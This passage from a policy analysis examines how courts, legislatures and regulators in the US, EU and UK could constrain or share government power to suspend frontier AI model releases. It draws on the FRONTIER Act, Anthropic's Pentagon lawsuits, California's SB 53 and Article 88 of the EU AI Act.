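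How strictly courts review the power would also depend on what officials test. A rule about whether a model can break into computer networks concerns conduct, and courts would probably judge it fairly leniently. A test of whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent concerns the content of text, so the government might have to show that its rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. That is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was near. Courts would almost certainly overturn a refusal to approve a model because of its political answers.

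Critics reply that speech and conduct are hard to separate in a system that works by producing text, and Mark and Scher concede that safety training can shift a model's political slant. A law could reduce this risk by barring officials from testing a model's political opinions or making its release depend on them.

### Why a specific statute matters

The free-speech argument applies even if Congress passes a law. If the executive acts without one, a developer can also argue that the executive has no authority to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. President Trump's general authority would be an equally poor basis for banning a model.

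Interpreting an old statute broadly to cover new powers has also become riskier. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show clear authorisation from Congress. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also decide what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Mark and Scher are certain that approval rules for AI would raise a major question, and they find no existing agency with the authority to restrict model releases in general.

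If a developer invoked the major questions doctrine against an export-control order, the government could reasonably respond by citing Justice Kavanaugh's 2025 statement that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The export-control statute also exempts the Commerce Department from the law normally used to challenge agency actions, so a developer would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or on the claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

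A separate rule limits how much power Congress can delegate. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power, but the Supreme Court last struck down a statute on this ground in 1935 and has accepted standards as loose as the "public interest". The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths and damage would easily meet this test, so the rule will not force Congress to draft a narrow power.

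Requests are harder to challenge than orders, because there may be nothing for a court to strike down. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. That might help a developer that could prove a threat, but it would have to be willing to sue the officials who would see its next model.

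### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and by autumn 2026 it had won in one court and lost in another. The Pentagon had used two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so the company filed two cases on March 9.

A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after taking two of the three actions it was defending, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after the Pentagon installed them. The government later abandoned that claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models.

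The Pentagon's conduct also did not fit the alleged danger. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic. The court found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, exceeded their authority under the statute and acted arbitrarily. The court added that the Pentagon could still buy AI from any supplier it chose.

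On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The statute in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation even without bad intent. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought this would let the government designate any contractor whose contract terms it disliked.

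The D.C. Circuit also disagreed with the California court that the events were retaliation, and saw them as a contract dispute. It allowed the hearing to come after the ban because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The second designation therefore remains in force, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

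These rulings are only a partial guide to how courts would treat a ban on releasing a model. A government choosing its own suppliers needs less justification than one that stops a company from selling to everyone else. But the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the designation would worry developers. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court would probably make a similar comparison if Commerce claimed that a model could help someone attack the power grid.

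Some critics of the California ruling still want judges to review government claims of national security. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute thinks the judge gave too little weight to the military's needs. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he agrees with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### Nineteen days under the FRONTIER Act

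| Government action | Court ruling | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic designation, announced February 27, 2026 | California court suspends it for the time being | 27 days |
| Anthropic designation, notified March 4, 2026 | D.C. Circuit declines to suspend it | 35 days |
| Same as the first row | California court's final judgment | 6 months |
| Same as the second row | D.C. Circuit's judgment | Nearly 7 months |
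| Order to Ralls, September 2012 | D.C. Circuit's judgment | Nearly 22 months |
| Order to LetterOne, December 2022 | High Court's judgment | 23 months |

Commerce's suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, shorter than any of these intervals. The California court issued its first ruling 17 days after Anthropic sued, so a developer that sued within a day or two of the suspension might just have obtained a ruling before it ended.

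Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that sued at once would usually have to wait. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no court may review, suspend or limit a provisional order until the commerce secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then challenge both orders, but only in the federal district court in Washington. That court must set a timetable within ten days and move as fast as it can. The restriction stays in force unless the court suspends it, which it can do only if the final order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

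Paragraph (7) contains a narrow exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress had no right to create the power. It is much less clear that a developer could argue that the secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the president, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California.

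A judge might stretch the exception by reasoning that the secretary has no authority to retaliate. American courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to bar constitutional claims unless it said so clearly, as the court did in *Ralls*. But the FRONTIER Act expressly provides that "no court shall have jurisdiction", and its listing of one kind of constitutional claim suggests that Congress meant to exclude the others.

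Suppose Commerce had suspended Fable 5 with a provisional order under section 8. It serves the order on June 12, and Anthropic asks for a hearing the next day. Commerce has until July 13 to rule, but it lifts the order on July 1. Because Commerce never issues a final order, Anthropic never gains the right to challenge the provisional one in court. A later ruling would not normally compensate Anthropic either, because courts can cancel an order in such suits but do not award damages.

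The same would be true if Commerce let the order lapse after the full 45 days. The bill's limit on repeat orders would not help much, because the developer's next model would probably count as a different one.

American courts sometimes hear a case after a restriction has ended, if it could happen again and would always end too soon for a court to rule. That doctrine would not help here, because it cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld. A developer might instead rely on the bill's clause on exclusive powers, which allows suits over a restriction "not taken in accordance with this section". That could describe a provisional order issued without the required notice. But the ban on early review makes an exception only for paragraph (7), so the developer would probably lose. Congress should state in the bill whether such a suit is allowed.

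Supporters can defend the delay by pointing out that a judge who wrongly suspended an order on its second day might let a dangerous model back online before anyone had examined it, and that the developer still gets a hearing at Commerce. But if models count as speech, a restriction of up to 45 days without access to a judge would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*. The ban on early review could then put the whole emergency power at risk.

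### Restraints outside the courtroom

Among the other restraints, written reasons have the best record. In California, the judge compared the government's memorandum with the evidence and rejected much of it. In planning cases, ministers' published decisions let opponents find legal errors, such as the one the government conceded at Iver. But reasons can arrive too late. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the Pentagon's written determination was dated March 3 and reached the company on March 19, ten days after the company sued. An AI statute should require the authority to deliver its reasons with the order, as the FRONTIER Act does when Commerce skips the usual notice.

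Published criteria have restrained officials less than their supporters might hope. The English and New Zealand planning criteria are too broad to exclude many large cases. Criteria are effective when they are specific enough for a court to recognize a breach.

Specific criteria for AI would also need frequent updates. According to Mark and Scher, a significant American regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. Together these stages can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Congress could shorten the process for technical updates and keep the full process for changes to the grounds for refusal.

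Decision deadlines have worked well in British investment screening, where ministers met the 30-day limit for every notification in the latest year. Britain has much less experience with expiry dates for the restrictions themselves, because final orders usually last until ministers change or revoke them. American emergency law is a discouraging precedent for expiry dates. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act's final orders have a similar weakness, since the secretary who issued an order also decides whether to renew it. The secretary must make a new finding each time, but this would help only if a court examined the finding seriously.

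Reports to the legislature can reveal patterns across cases. People outside the British government know how rarely ministers call in a deal, and how often the buyer has links to China, only because of the annual figures on investment screening. But the reports come out after decisions are made and seldom explain a particular one. Congressional committees could do more under the FRONTIER Act, which would send them each order within three days. They would still need to persuade the secretary or the full Congress to act.

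Legislatures find it hard to reverse a decision once the executive has made it. In Britain, either House of Parliament can reject ministers' statement on investment call-ins, but call-ins already made still stand. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

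Congress would have more influence if restrictions expired by default. A statute could end a restriction after, say, 180 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would then need Congress's support to continue the restriction, instead of Congress needing two-thirds of both chambers to end it over a veto. But a deadlocked Congress could let a dangerous model back onto the market, so this would suit long restrictions better than emergencies.

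The clearest example of a restraint that changed a result comes from New Zealand, where an independent board of inquiry refused to approve a flyover proposed by the government's own transport agency. But appointed bodies and officials are politically vulnerable. England's Infrastructure Planning Commission was abolished, and CAISI's director was removed. A federal judge, who holds office for life, is much harder to remove.

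American surveillance law shows how a judge could review emergency action without delaying it. In urgent cases the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let Commerce suspend a model at once but require the department to persuade a judge within a week. Under such a statute, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable 5 suspension by June 19, twelve days before the model returned.

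Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it approves the great majority of applications. That court usually hears only the government's side, whereas an AI developer would be in the courtroom with its own experts, and *Ralls* supports giving the developer the unclassified evidence. The judge would decide only whether Commerce had enough evidence to keep the model offline while the examination continued, not whether the model was safe. This would require more of Commerce in the first week than the FRONTIER Act does, but less than Anthropic's draft, under which a judge would have to agree before Commerce could stop a model.

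## Whether central decisions should displace states, regulators and national authorities

Courts can protect a developer from a central authority that oversteps. States and regulators worry instead that the authority will take over work they already do. How much they would lose depends on whether the law lets the central authority decide individual cases or takes away their powers altogether.

A call-in moves a single decision to central government. When the Welsh government called in the Cardiff data centre, the council could no longer decide that application but kept its authority over all the others. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, removes the authority to make rules. It could stop California from making certain rules for AI developers even if no federal official examined their models.

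Congress could let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous models while leaving every state law in place, or it could override state laws without creating a federal power to suspend models. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, but it gave no federal agency a veto over a release, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out.

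American debates combine federal call-in powers with preemption of state law partly because sponsors put both in the same bills, where preemption can win over companies that would otherwise oppose new federal duties. They also do so because no state currently decides whether a developer may release a model. A federal call-in would take that decision from the developer, so the states stand to lose only their rules.

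### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law written for frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

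The largest developers must publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws with the June draft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
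|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Can the state stop a release? | No | No | No |

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

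A developer in California could publish an alarming report and release the model the same day. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company that had promised to hold back such a model would break the law by releasing it. But a $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to earn billions.

Both California and New York considered going further. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the final version of the RAISE Act left it out.

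### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

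Federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress can override state laws, but the order cannot, because it is a president's instructions to his own officials. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state laws.

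The administration has had some success against state AI laws without a court ruling. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill that a House committee had approved without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reports. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause.

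### Section 9 and the change to a federal minimum

Only an act of Congress can settle whether federal decisions displace state AI laws, and the proposals in Congress have become narrower. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft limited preemption to three years and to state laws that specifically regulated model development.

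Even that wording covered more than catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the wording would also have displaced a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that development and deployment are hard to separate. A law on how companies offer chatbots governs deployment, but it may also govern development if a company can comply only by retraining the model. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court.

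Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) replaced this with a list of subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and control over what their agencies buy.

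A court might decide that SB 53's duties are not "new" under the clause, because the law has been in force since January 2026. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

It is also unclear how Section 9 applies to small models. The section refers to "an AI model", not only to frontier models, but the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A court would have to decide whether a state could demand safety reports on a biology model below the compute threshold. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature anticipates that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation.

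The most important part of section 9 for a call-in power is its definition of auditing, which includes any requirement for a developer to obtain "approval as a condition of" training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. The bill as introduced would therefore probably stop a state from creating its own licence. The clause in section 8 that makes emergency orders the only route would not stop a state, because it binds only federal officials.

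One small part of the bill does work like a call-in from the states. A state attorney general who opts in can sue a very large developer for breaking the rules on outside verification. If the US attorney general later sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding result. The state keeps its authority to bring other cases. An administration could abuse this to protect a developer by suing it and then settling cheaply.

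On November 19, Trahan announced that her revision would turn section 9 into "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

Under a federal minimum, someone has to decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one. Suppose the federal rule required a report within 72 hours of every incident. California's ordinary limit of 15 days would be weaker, but its 24-hour limit for imminent danger would be stricter. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, California would lose the 15-day limit and keep the 24-hour one. If it compared them as a whole, it would have to decide whether faster reports in rare emergencies made up for slower reports in all other cases.

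The change could also reopen the question of state licences. A law requiring California's permission before a release would, at least nominally, protect people more than a federal law without that requirement. Trahan will need to specify in the text whether the minimum allows such state laws.

### One model and fifty states

One argument for uniform rules is that a developer trains one set of weights and uses it to serve customers everywhere. If California required a change to the weights, people in Texas would get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. In its March framework, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

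*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 panel where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, described conflicting duties in online safety law. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Schruers thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most.

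His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in judging three laws for the handful of companies at the frontier.

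States have a good answer on those three laws, because a developer can comply with all of them by publishing one framework, reporting within the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept reports made under a comparable federal rule instead of requiring separate ones, which avoids duplication and preserves the state's authority.

States also acted when Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 helps later legislators by making companies disclose evidence, since acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but developers still had to publish their own reports under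 California law. If Congress displaced that law and a later administration neglected the federal one, the public could lose both.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the June draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ted Lieu, who sponsored the Kill Switch Act and joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reports.

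According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, California's SB 53 displaces local laws on frontier developers adopted after January 1, 2025, much as Congress might displace California's laws. The state's legislators evidently saw the value of uniform rules over a patchwork of local ones.

The argument for uniformity is much stronger against state vetoes than against state reporting rules, because a second veto can delay a release for everyone, while a second report adds some paperwork for the developer. If each of the fifty states independently had a 2% chance of delaying any given release, at least one state would delay about 64% of releases. A developer could sometimes release a model everywhere except in the state that objected, but not with open weights.

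The Institute for Law & AI similarly thought that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a bill like it with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### Article 88 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union decided in advance who would enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide these models. A French or Irish regulator cannot use those rules to fine a developer for a poor safety evaluation or to order a model's recall. This is closer to preemption than to a call-in, because the national regulator never has a case for the Commission to take over.

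National authorities mainly supervise AI systems, which are products built on models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office also has a role in supervising these products if the same company made both the model and the product, as with many chatbots.

The Act gives national authorities two ways to ask for help. Under Article 88, they can request that the Commission use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work, but the Commission has no deadline to answer and does not have to act. Article 75 applies only when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. The authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and within 30 days the office must supply the information it considers relevant. This route will matter more once the Act's delayed rules for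 high-risk systems apply.

Under Article 79, a national authority can restrict a dangerous AI system in its own country if the company does not fix the problem, and the restriction can take effect before the Commission decides whether it is justified. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission reviews the restriction. If it finds the restriction justified, every member state must take appropriate action against the system, and if not, the first country must withdraw it.

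Few of the 27 EU member states could recruit enough people to evaluate a frontier model, which is a practical reason to enforce the rules centrally. EU data-protection law instead gives the lead role to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters. This put Ireland in charge of supervising many of the largest technology companies and led to years of complaints about slow enforcement. But the Commission's power over frontier models is exclusive, so if it hesitated to restrict an American model because of a trade dispute, for example, no national authority could use the same rules to step in.

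Article 88 of the AI Act prevents national regulators from enforcing the Act's rules on models, but they might still make a model unavailable under other laws, such as data-protection law, which the Act leaves in place. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks.

### What a British minister could call in

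British regulators apply existing law to AI within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, Ofcom covers online safety, the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper gave them five common principles but did not create an AI regulator. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

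The government has not introduced those rules. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The inspection power the government proposed in October would give ministers evidence about a model but no power over its release.

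None of the existing regulators decides whether a developer may release a general-purpose model. In October 2023, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office warned Snap that it might have to stop processing British users' data for My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Snap improved its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following year. A minister with the power to call in that case would have decided whether Snap had properly considered its users' privacy, not whether OpenAI should have released the underlying model.

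A British minister can intervene in a newspaper merger on public-interest grounds and take the final decision from the competition regulator, because the regulator already reviews mergers. No British regulator reviews AI model releases, so a minister could only take that decision from the developer.

A call-in power could be easier to introduce in Britain because existing regulators would lose nothing. A single AI regulator might meet more resistance if it took over their work. The human rights committee's proposal therefore raises the question of whether a medical regulator or an AI specialist should oversee a hospital's diagnostic software. Parliament could create a call-in power without settling that question.

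### Referring cases upward

The same division of work could suit all three systems. States, sector regulators and national authorities would keep their powers over how people use AI. They could refer a model to the centre if they thought it dangerous, but only the centre could delay its training or release. Fiefia supports a similar division, in which the states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

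Dividing authority between the states and central government works well when the danger comes from a particular use. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. It did not need to restrict the underlying models, and people in other states could keep using them. A federal official deciding whether a model could help someone attack the power grid would have no reason to intervene in the therapy ban.

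The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for referrals, because a state can refer only what it knows about. OpenAI is based in California, but under SB 53 a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control. Hugging Face could have reported it, since members of the public can send reports to the state. For referrals to work, California would need to count a break-in at another company as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

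Lower bodies could also turn a power over use into a veto. For example, a state could overrule the centre within its borders by banning every use of a model the centre had cleared. To prevent this, Congress could let states regulate particular uses, such as therapy or hiring, but not ban a model in general for a risk the centre had already considered. A state could still ban automated hiring decisions, even if that made one company's model nearly useless to recruiters.

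The centre should also have to answer referrals. The right to ask under Article 88 is weak because it carries no right to a reply. An AI statute could give the centre 14 days to call in the model or explain in writing why it will not, and require it to publish the explanation once that is safe. If the danger is urgent, the state could restrict a particular use in the meantime, much as a European country can restrict a dangerous product before the Commission rules. The centre would then have to confirm or end the restriction.

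The FRONTIER Act already has part of this arrangement. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the outside verifiers' reports, including a report within seven days if a verifier decided that its earlier favourable finding no longer held. But only the verifier has a duty to refer a model to the commerce secretary for an emergency order. An attorney general who read an alarming report could write to the secretary, who would not have to reply. A short amendment would give the states a formal right of referral.

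It would also make narrower preemption easier to defend. Congress could bar states from requiring permission for training or release while keeping Trahan's federal minimum for transparency, audits and incident reports. States would lose the option of creating a veto, which none has yet done, but the remaining duties would still let them notice when the federal government is ignoring a problem.

However, the ban on state vetoes should take effect only once a federal body has the power and staff to judge a model. If Congress imposed the ban earlier, nobody could lawfully stop a dangerous release across the country.
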